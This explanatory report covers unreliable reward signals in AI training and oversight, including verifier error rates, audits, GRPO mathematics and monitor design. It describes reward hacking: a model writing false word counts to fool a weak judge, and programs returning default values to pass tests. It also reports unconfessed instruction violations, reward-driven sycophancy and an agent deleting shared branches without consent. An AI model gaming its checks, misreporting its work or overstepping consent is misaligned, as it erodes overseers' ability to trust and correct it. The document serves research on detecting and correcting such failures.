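# Correcting, Filtering and Combining Unreliable Reward Scores and Self-Reports in AI Training and Oversight

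## Reward scores, proxies and self-reports as imperfect measurements

Large language models learn from scores on their answers, as training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. Once a model is in use, often as an agent that runs commands on somebody's computer, similar scoring determines which of its actions go ahead. People cannot score that many answers and actions, so programs and other models do most of the scoring, and sometimes the model reports on itself.

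These grades are measurements, and they can be wrong. Developers want the true reward, which is the score an output would get if they could measure what they care about without error, but they usually have a proxy that tracks it well enough most of the time. Conditioning a signal means correcting, smoothing, weighting or discarding a measurement before anything acts on it. The phrase comes from electronics, where engineers clean up a sensor's output before the rest of the circuit uses it. How well conditioning works depends mainly on whether the errors are random or vary with what the model did.

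Even the true reward depends on what the designers choose to reward. In an example from *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a checker that looks only at the final answer to a maths problem passes a right answer that rests on flawed steps. This is a mistake if the designers want valid reasoning, but correct if they care only about the answer.

### The training loop and the oversight loop

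Researchers call a model in training a policy and treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, which training changes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of training into four steps. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and a program or a trained model scores each one. The training software then compares each score with the rest of the group, and an update raises the probability of the outputs that beat the average and lowers that of the others. When an output gets a higher score than it deserves, the update makes it more common. The next round starts with the changed policy, so the scorer receives more of the outputs it gets wrong.

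The oversight loop scores a model's conduct without changing the model. It compares the score with a threshold, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it for investigation. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a loop for Anthropic's coding agent. The agent can read files or edit code inside the project without a check. Before anything riskier, such as a shell command or a web request, a classifier looks at the user's messages and the agent's commands. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reviews whatever was flagged, writing out its reasoning. A blocked agent receives the refusal and tries a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in a human. Anthropic has since turned this loop on by default for its individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*,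 2026).

### Five signals and how each can mislead

A verifier is any program or model that marks an output as acceptable or not. For code, it is usually a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, accepts a proposed fix only if it passes every hidden test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A fix that repairs the bug without defining a function of that name would fail. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. One SWE-Bench Pro task specified a single space where the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Tests can also be too lax. In the audit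 that article covers, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers found tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed.

Developers train reward models on human or AI preferences to give each answer a single number, which has to stand for correctness, completeness, honesty and style all at once. That number depends heavily on the data behind it. For a ChatGPT update in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but clicks record whether an answer pleased someone, and people can be pleased by a bad answer. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI partly blames this signal for the update's flattering, overly agreeable manner. The company believes the signal helped weaken the main reward, which had been holding such behaviour in check.

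A judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately trained a model against a weak judge. The tasks set word counts for each sentence. One asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was poor at counting, and the model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of some other length. The judge caught fewer and fewer of the failures as training went on.

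Monitors, such as the classifier in Claude Code, flag suspected misbehaviour. The classifier is meant to stop cases like one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) can resemble permission to overwrite the project's history, even though the user has not agreed to that.

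The remaining signal is the self-report, meaning a model's statements about its own conduct, confidence, aims or likely behaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its answer with a "confession", which lists the instructions that applied and states whether the answer met each one. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. In the letter-writing task, the model labelled its sentences with false counts and then reported in the confession that the counts were wrong. The self-report was therefore more accurate than the judge's rating of the same letter, but self-reports come from the system under scrutiny and can be wrong for different reasons.

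### Observed score, true score and error

One equation covers all five:

$$\text{observed score} = \text{true score} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a judge gives 8 out of 10 to an essay that deserves 6. Perhaps 1.5 of the extra points are bias, because the judge favors long essays, and the other 0.5 is noise from that particular run. On a second run the noise may vanish or change sign, but the judge will still add the 1.5 points. The *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* from EFSA, the European Union's food-safety agency, distinguishes the two using the example of an infinitely large study, in which noise would average out but bias would remain.

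Many uses of a score require only that it rank outputs correctly, and for these a constant bias does no harm. A judge that adds two points to every essay still ranks them correctly. A bias that differs from one output to the next is a problem because it can change the ranking.

Pass/fail signals need slightly different terms, because their errors come in only two kinds. A verifier's false positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. The terms are reversed for a monitor, where a positive is a flag. A false positive blocks a harmless action, and a false negative lets a dangerous one through.

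The disclosure rate is the share of a model's failures or rule violations that it reports. It is more useful for judging self-reports than the share of all cases that are unreported violations, but the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI gives the second figure for its confessions, under the name "false negatives". Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, in 4.4% of all cases the model broke an instruction and did not confess. If the model broke instructions in half of all cases, it left about 9% of its violations unreported; if it broke them in a fifth, it left 22% unreported.

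Youden's index, written J, combines a verifier's two error rates:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

At J = 1 the verifier is perfect. At J = 0 it passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdict carries no information. Below zero it favours the bad ones. J also has a direct meaning in terms of reward. Let the true reward be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average observed reward is then

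$$\text{average observed reward} = \text{false positive rate} + J \times \text{true reward}$$

A bad output receives an average reward equal to the verifier's false positive rate, and a good output receives J more than that on average.

### A running example

In an invented example, a coding model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks, and 300 are correct. The verifier is a test suite with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, so J is 0.7. It passes 240 of the 300 correct programs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, for a total of 310. This total is close to the true 300 only because the 70 wrong programs that passed nearly offset the 60 correct ones that failed. It therefore doesn't show that the tests judge individual programs accurately, and 23% of the programs that passed are wrong.

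Now suppose the 70 false positives have a common cause. Each program catches every error and returns a default value, which the tests happen to accept. Training rewards this trick, so the policy uses it more, and the false positive rate climbs to 50%.

| | At the first audit | After the policy learns the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 300 | 300 |
| Correct and passed | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong and passed | 70 | 350 |
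| Total passed | 310 | 590 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 23% | 59% |
| J | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The pass rate has almost doubled, although the model is no better at programming. The test suite is the same, but its error rate rose because the programs it tests changed.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly good or bad. The rates of random errors stay the same throughout training. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other property, such as the answer's format, a keyword, or how close a wrong number is to the right one. Its rates can change during training because the policy may learn to produce or avoid that property.

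Exploitable errors are the dangerous ones. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior that triggers it. The default-value trick is an example. A wrong entry in an answer key is systematic but normally not exploitable, because the error is tied to a particular question and the policy can't choose its questions. A checker that rejects correct answers in an unusual format isn't exploitable either, because the policy gains nothing by triggering the rejection and can learn to use another format.

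Most of the algebra assumes that errors are random. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that their two error rates do not vary with the prompt or the output. They add that real verifiers violate this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a false positive more likely, and that the rates then become averages over the mix of outputs being scored. The 10% in the running example was such an average, so it depended on the policy's outputs at the time of the audit as much as on the tests.

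Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem when they compare disease rates between exposed and unexposed people, because some of the diagnoses are wrong. They call misdiagnosis non-differential if it is equally likely in both groups and differential if it is more likely in one. Error is also differential when illness distorts the record of exposure. Recall bias is a standard example, and *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* lists it among the ways disease status can affect the error. EFSA's guidance notes that non-differential errors about exposure tend, with some exceptions, to make an effect look smaller than it is.

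The comparison carries over to training if one reads "exposed" as "uses a certain approach" and "diseased" as "correct". Say that approach A gives correct programs 50% of the time and approach B 30%. With the error rates of the running example for both, the tests pass 45% of A's programs and 31% of B's. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14, which is J times 20, and A still leads. But if B is the approach that uses the trick, and its false positive rate is 50%, the tests pass 59% of its programs and the worse approach wins. (The vocabularies clash at one point. Epidemiologists class both kinds of misclassification as systematic error, because neither goes away in a larger study. In the literature on verifiers, "random" roughly means non-differential.)

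### How a score changes the policy

The policy gradient is the rule that turns scores into learning. For each output it finds the small change to the model's parameters that would make that output more probable, and it takes a step in that direction if the output did better than expected, or the opposite way if it did worse. In the form that Rad and colleagues give,

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

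θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and G for the number of outputs in the group. The policy gives output y for prompt x with probability π(y|x), and the gradient term is the direction that raises that probability. The verifier affects the update only through the advantage, A.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, computes A from the group itself:

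$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where r is the reward. In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If three programs out of ten pass, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.53 and each failure −0.65. A wrong program that slipped through gets the same +1.53 as a correct one. If all ten pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

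Subtracting the mean removes any bias that all the outputs share, which is why J matters more than the false positive rate by itself. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap in advantage between good and bad outputs equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the running example the gap is 1.51, compared with 2.18 for a perfect verifier, so on average training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but more weakly. However, before the policy has learned anything, a program with the default-value trick passes every time, while a correct program passes four times in five. Over a large group, the trick therefore gets an average advantage of 1.49 and correct programs get 1.06, so the most rewarded behaviour is a wrong one even though the overall J is 0.7.

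Many training runs also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the model as it stood before this stage of training. Cai and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's outputs of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An output whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% contributes log 10, or about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.23 off a reward of 1. The penalty slows the drift towards an exploit, but it reduces the reward just as much for an equal shift towards better programming, because it measures distance from the old policy and not the quality of the outputs.

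### The order of work

A total of 310 passes looks healthy but doesn't show the scoring errors, so the first step is to count the errors of each kind in an audit set, a sample of outputs with trusted labels. The next step is to find out whether the errors follow some property of the output and whether the policy could learn to produce that property. Correction comes after this diagnosis because the usual formulas assume fixed error rates. Smoothing and combining follow. Smoothing averages repeated readings of one signal, and combining pools several judges or reward models, but neither removes errors that the readings or judges share. The model's self-reports can then be added, weighted by their track record. Acting on the signal, by updating the policy or blocking an action, should come only after these steps. The errors then need to be measured again, because the updated policy writes different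 programs and the 10% error rate from the first audit may have become 50%.

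## Measuring how often and in what way a signal errs

The 310 passes in the running example don't show how many of the verdicts were wrong, and more verdicts from the same test suite wouldn't either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that a training run's own records are generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. An audit set supplies the missing information because its labels come from another source.

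### Drawing and labelling the audit set

The audited outputs should be a random sample of what the policy writes now. A verifier that catches one model's mistakes may miss another's, so an audit on a public benchmark or last month's outputs can mislead. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions and their own without a reference answer. In mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a false positive rate (the share of wrong solutions it accepted) of 32% on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and 83% on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models tended to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while the stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. However, the study compared different models, not one policy before and after training. Gupta and Joshi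 treat it as a hypothesis that checkers with a reference answer get worse in the same way during a training run.

A random draw contains few correct outputs when the policy is weak. Zhou and colleagues therefore sampled 64 solutions for each model and problem and kept eight, four right and four wrong where possible. A balanced set gives good estimates of both error rates, because each rate is measured on only the correct outputs or only the wrong ones. It can't show what share of the passes is wrong, because that depends on the natural mix of correct and wrong outputs. In the running example that share is 23%, but a balanced set would put it at 11%.

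Labels should come from a method that doesn't share the signal's weaknesses. People can label a few hundred outputs. For larger audits, researchers usually have a strong model label the outputs, then check some of the labels by hand. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to label 8,000 answers to maths problems and compared 1,000 of those labels with human ones. Agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. *TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) looked for correct answers among those a checker had rejected, and counted an answer only if two different models both judged it correct. The researchers read 200 of these cases and found one mistake. That check covers only answers both models accepted, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the method missed.

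False negatives in mathematics can be measured without any labelling. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers into forms that are equal by construction, so any rejection is a proven error. The drawbacks are that the rewrites are not the policy's own outputs and that the method does not measure false positives.

Using a stricter test as the source of truth introduces errors of its own. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that label noise also complicates comparisons between judges, because it looks like an error they all share.

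### How many labels an audit needs

False positives and false negatives need separate estimates, and each has its own sample size. For a rate p and a margin of error d, at the usual 95% confidence, the number of cases is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

To estimate a false positive rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, an audit needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384 cases. All of them must be truly bad outputs, because a good output can't be a false positive. If 30% of the policy's outputs are good, the auditor has to label about 550 to find 384 bad ones.

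The same 550 labels contain only about 165 good outputs, so the estimate of the false negative rate is less precise, with a margin of 6 points on a rate of 20%. The uncertainty in both error rates carries over to J, which would be 0.7 give or take 0.07 in the running example. Estimating the false negative rate to within 3 points as well would take about 680 good outputs, or nearly 2,300 labels.

The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when the audit finds no errors. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If n cases show no error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 bad outputs and no false positives, a rate of 1% remains possible, because a verifier with that rate would make no errors on 300 cases about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 1% rate matters in training, where a policy may write hundreds of thousands of outputs.

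All of these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and outputs to the same prompt are not, because a checker that can't read one correct answer to a question often can't read the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one prompt, though the shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of it. Taken at face value, this correlation means that a sample made up of groups of eight carries as much information as an independent sample 4.7 times smaller (1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.7), so the 550 labels would be worth about 117 independent ones. An auditor who can collect 550 labels should therefore spread them over 550 prompts.

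When the labels come from a language model, a larger sample can make the result more misleading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tests this on 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Three judges scored each contest under five wordings of the prompt. Intervals computed from one judge and one wording should contain the right value 95% of the time. They came reasonably close with 100 contests, but with 2,000 they did so only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had narrowed them around the result specific to that judge and wording. Part of the labelling budget is better spent on a second judge and other wordings.

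### Looking for systematic errors

An overall error rate doesn't show whether errors are random or systematic. The usual test is to break the rate down by features that might vary with the policy or the prompts, such as format, length, topic, difficulty and source model. If errors are random, the rates should differ across groups only by chance.

Maths verifiers often differ widely in the share of correct answers they accept. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations of common verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers on identical inputs. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the answers. In one default configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. Gupta and Joshi mention that the audit also found a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference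 is 10,000 or more. An audit that didn't sort answers by size would probably have missed this error.

How often a verifier errs also depends on how hard the problem is. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, verifiers wrongly rejected 49% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A verifier without a reference answer tends to solve the problem itself and compare, so when its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct one. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifier had made this mistake in 39% of the false negatives on hard problems.

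Each breakdown also leaves less data per category. Splitting 384 bad outputs evenly across five topics leaves about 77 per topic, and the margin of error around a 10% rate grows from 3 percentage points to nearly 7. With enough categories, one of them will look bad by luck. A suspicious category is a reason to draw a fresh sample from it and measure again.

Breakdowns can only find errors that the policy's current outputs trigger. To find others, auditors test the signal on outputs they know are bad and count how many it accepts. Judges do poorly on these tests. Gupta and Joshi report that superficial cues with no relevant content raised the average false positive rate to between 6% and 81% for four models released in 2024, and that larger judges were not reliably safer. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to fool, in up to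 78% of cases by the survey's count. Verifiers that give only a verdict were fooled much less often.

A verifier's ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a policy can learn to fool it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier until fewer of the answers it accepted were wrong and it accepted more of the right ones than the original model did. The policy then learned to fool the fine-tuned verifier, although the original had worked well as a reward.

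A verifier that withstands one probe may still fail under further attempts. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, an automated attacker tried to write known-wrong patches that would still pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying, and a policy in training gets far more attempts than this attacker did.

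### A running estimate from second-checker appeals

A full audit is too expensive to repeat at every training step. Cai and colleagues keep a running estimate of the false negative rate by sending a random tenth of a rule-based checker's rejections to a second checker, a small language model. They divide the number of overturned rejections by the sampling share to estimate the total, a method known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If the second checker overturns F rejections out of a share q, and the first checker accepted P outputs, then

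$$\text{estimated false negative rate} = \frac{F/q}{F/q + P}$$

Cai and colleagues also add tiny constants to avoid division by zero. (The main text of their paper prints a different denominator, which would make the "rate" about 10 when q is a tenth. The version above follows their appendix.)

In the running example, the tests reject 690 programs, of which 60 are correct. A random tenth of these rejected programs is 69, about six of them correct, and dividing six by 0.1 recovers the 60. With P = 310, the formula gives 16%, which is too low because the formula treats every accepted program as correct. That assumption is reasonable for rule-based maths checkers, but not for this test suite. Replacing 310 with 240, the number of accepted programs expected to be correct based on the first audit, raises the estimate to the true 20%.

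Six correct programs is a small count, and by chance the sample could easily have contained two or ten, which would have made the estimate 8% or 29%. Cai and colleagues reduce this variation with a moving average that gives each new value a weight of a tenth. Averaging doesn't remove the second checker's mistakes, however, and scaling up from the sample multiplies them by ten. If the checker wrongly accepted 5% of the 63 incorrect programs in the sample, that would add about three cases and raise the estimate from 20% to 27%. The method needs little compute, though. One training run took 8,255 calls to the small model, which overturned 27% of the rejections it checked.

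Appeals against rejections don't reveal false positives. To measure those, a random sample of acceptances must also go to a second checker that can recognise the errors the first one missed.

### What audits have found

Checkers that use fixed rules to compare a final answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and that share fell as the models writing the answers got stronger. In general science, Gupta and Joshi found that the share of correct answers accepted was 35% to 58%.

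Xu and colleagues ran the largest audit of this kind. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that a widely used checker had rejected. Of these, 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The most common reasons for rejecting correct answers were differences in language, formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false negative rate, which would also depend on how many correct answers the checker accepted. In the running example, 9% of the rejected programs are correct, while the false negative rate is 20%.

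Language models used as verifiers more often accept bad answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues found that a language model wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected 81, while a rule-based checker wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 52. The survey gives these counts as percentages of all 500 answers (33.6%, 16.2% and 10.4%), which are easy to mistake for false positive and false negative rates. If half of the 500 answers were correct, the language model's false positive rate would be 67% and its false negative rate 32%, so J would be close to zero. Under the same assumption, the rule-based checker would have made no false positives among 250 wrong answers, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

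Test suites for code also usually err by accepting incorrect programs, because they leave some behaviour untested. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, an early coding benchmark, 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 29%. Even for formal proofs, the proof checker Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

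There are exceptions in both directions. One reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong answers in a test with artificially corrupted solutions, but rejected 39% of right ones. When language models wrote replacement tests for coding tasks, 62% of the tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker examines and who built it, and that the type of checker predicts it poorly. A developer who knows only that the reward comes from "unit tests" or "a judge" therefore still has to measure in which direction it errs.

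### Testing the signal on the choice it will drive

For signals with a numerical score, the common check is correlation with trusted scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how this can go wrong. The task was to pick the best of four answers to the same prompt, for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the data came with reference scores. Across all answers the correlation between the two was 0.47, which many teams would accept. The useful measure is how much of the possible gain the judge's choices deliver:

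$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Recovery was 21%. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, where guessing would find it 25% of the time.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and the judge's scores reflected that. These differences made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. They do not help in choosing among answers to one prompt, and when Landesberg removed them, the correlation dropped to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to a prompt got the same score 67% of the time. In Landesberg's example, four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score,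 the choice is random and yields about 0.74 on average, however well the judge tells easy prompts from hard ones.

Landesberg then ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
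| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Better judges help, but overall correlation makes all five look more accurate than they are. Correlation also depends heavily on which answers are used in the test. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main experiment, correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. An audit should therefore use candidate answers that are as close in quality as those the judge will face.

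Rescaling the scores without changing their order raised overall correlation by 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because the judge still picked the same answers. In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge which of two answers was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But with four candidates and a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Landesberg estimates that a judge becomes useful for choosing among four answers at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4.

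Landesberg did not train any models, but the result is relevant to GRPO, which also compares only answers to the same prompt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides some direct evidence from training, using tasks in which a program can check both a decision and the reason given for it. A verifier that checked only the decision preferred a faithful explanation to an unfaithful one no more often than chance, and another flawed verifier preferred the unfaithful one in 21% of such comparisons. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each flawed verifier, the rate of wrong choices and the direction of the error, measured before training, predicted how the run would go wrong.

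### A reporting checklist

Few studies describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for such reports, and its main items also work as a list for a developer's own records:

- the verifier's name, version and settings, including how it extracts the answer, with the grader for the final evaluation listed separately
- false positive and false negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training
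- whether the errors are random or systematic, tested separately for false positives and false negatives
- for a model-based verifier, the results of adversarial probes and the share of invalid responses
- a trusted reward recorded beside the training reward, for several random seeds and for both the best and the final version of the policy
- results by category and by problem, for more than one model family, on benchmarks newer than the model, with a random reward as a baseline
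- for rewards computed without a reference answer, how often the reward agrees with the true one
- an audit of the reference labels, and public release of the verdicts and code

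## How random and exploitable errors affect training

An audit measures how often a signal is wrong, and the effect of those errors on the model can be worked out from the policy gradient. Random errors make the average update smaller but don't change its direction. Exploitable errors also turn the update towards outputs that the verifier scores too highly.

### Deriving the effect on the update

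Write the observed reward for an output y as the true reward plus an error, r̃(y) = r(y) + e(y). The true reward is 1 or 0, so the error is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. Let s(y) stand for the gradient term ∇ log π(y|x), the direction that makes y more probable. The average update is then

$$E[\tilde r\, s] = E[r\, s] + E[e\, s]$$

The clean gradient is E[r s], the update that a perfect verifier would give, and E[e s] is the contribution of the errors.

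The average of s over the policy's own outputs is zero. Probabilities add up to one, so raising some must lower others, and the effects cancel. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore changes nothing on average.

With random errors, the observed reward is on average the false positive rate plus J times the true reward. The false positive rate is a constant, so it averages out of the update and leaves

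$$E[\tilde r\, s] = J \, E[r\, s]$$

The errors leave the update's direction unchanged but multiply its length by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too, so its factor is slightly different (0.69 instead of 0.7 in the running example). *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the factor is exactly J for Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division.

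Systematic errors add another term. Let δ(y) be how much more often the verifier accepts y than it accepts the average output of the same correctness. Then

$$E[\tilde r\, s] = J \, E[r\, s] + \text{Cov}(\delta, s)$$

The covariance pushes the policy towards outputs that the verifier overrates, which have a positive δ. By construction, δ averages to zero among the correct outputs and among the wrong ones, so it does not affect the overall error rates.

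In the running example, 300 of the 1,000 programs are correct and pass 80% of the time. Another 70 use the default-value trick and always pass, and the other 630 never pass. Suppose the policy has one parameter for each of these three kinds of program. The gradient for each parameter is that kind's share of the outputs times the difference between its average reward and the overall average.

| | Correct | Wrong, with the trick | Wrong, without it |
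|---|---|---|---|
| Push from a perfect verifier | +0.210 | −0.021 | −0.189 |
| The same, times J | +0.147 | −0.015 | −0.132 |
| Covariance term | 0 | +0.063 | −0.063 |
| Actual push | +0.147 | +0.048 | −0.195 |

If the errors were random and occurred at the same rates, training would still discourage the trick. The covariance term is about four times as large as that effect and has the opposite sign, so training encourages the trick.

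The damage can take a while to show. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of each kind of program by a factor that grows exponentially with its average reward, as Rad and colleagues derive for an update with a KL penalty for leaving the current policy. The share of correct programs first rises from 30% to 63%. By then 30% of the programs use the trick and the pass rate has reached 80%, so a correct program no longer scores above average. After that, the correct share falls towards zero while the pass rate keeps climbing. Early gains, even in true accuracy, are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

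### Random errors: learning, stalling and collapse

Rad and colleagues turn the result for random errors into a prediction about a whole training run. If p is the probability that the policy's answer to a prompt is wrong, then in the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, \big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the step size and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative, and at J = 0 there is no systematic change. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the answers are right, so training is fastest on problems of medium difficulty. It is zero when the policy never answers correctly, because there is then nothing to reinforce.

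To test the prediction, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts. Each run made two passes through the data without a KL penalty, and the results are averages over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
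| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy barely changed at J = 0 and fell almost to zero at J = −0.1. The verifier may not be the only cause of that collapse, since failing models tend to write longer answers, and the training software gives no reward to answers that exceed the length limit.

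At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their theory of the final stage of training, but that theory predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, the opposite of this result. The division by σ is a more likely reason. When few programs are correct, a verifier that rejects most correct ones passes almost nothing, so σ is small and each pass earns a large advantage. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. With only false negatives, many groups of eight programs contain no pass, which narrows this difference but doesn't reverse it.

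In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a strong model can tolerate a lot of random error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and flipped the rewards on a random share of them. With 40% flipped, J is 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

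Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. They argue that a wrong answer from a strong model often contains useful reasoning, so rewarding it does limited harm.

One test of this idea ignored the answers and rewarded only the appearance of 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.2% accuracy, then declined because it began re-examining its reasoning repeatedly until it ran out of space to answer. The phrases were therefore a useful proxy at first but later became exploitable.

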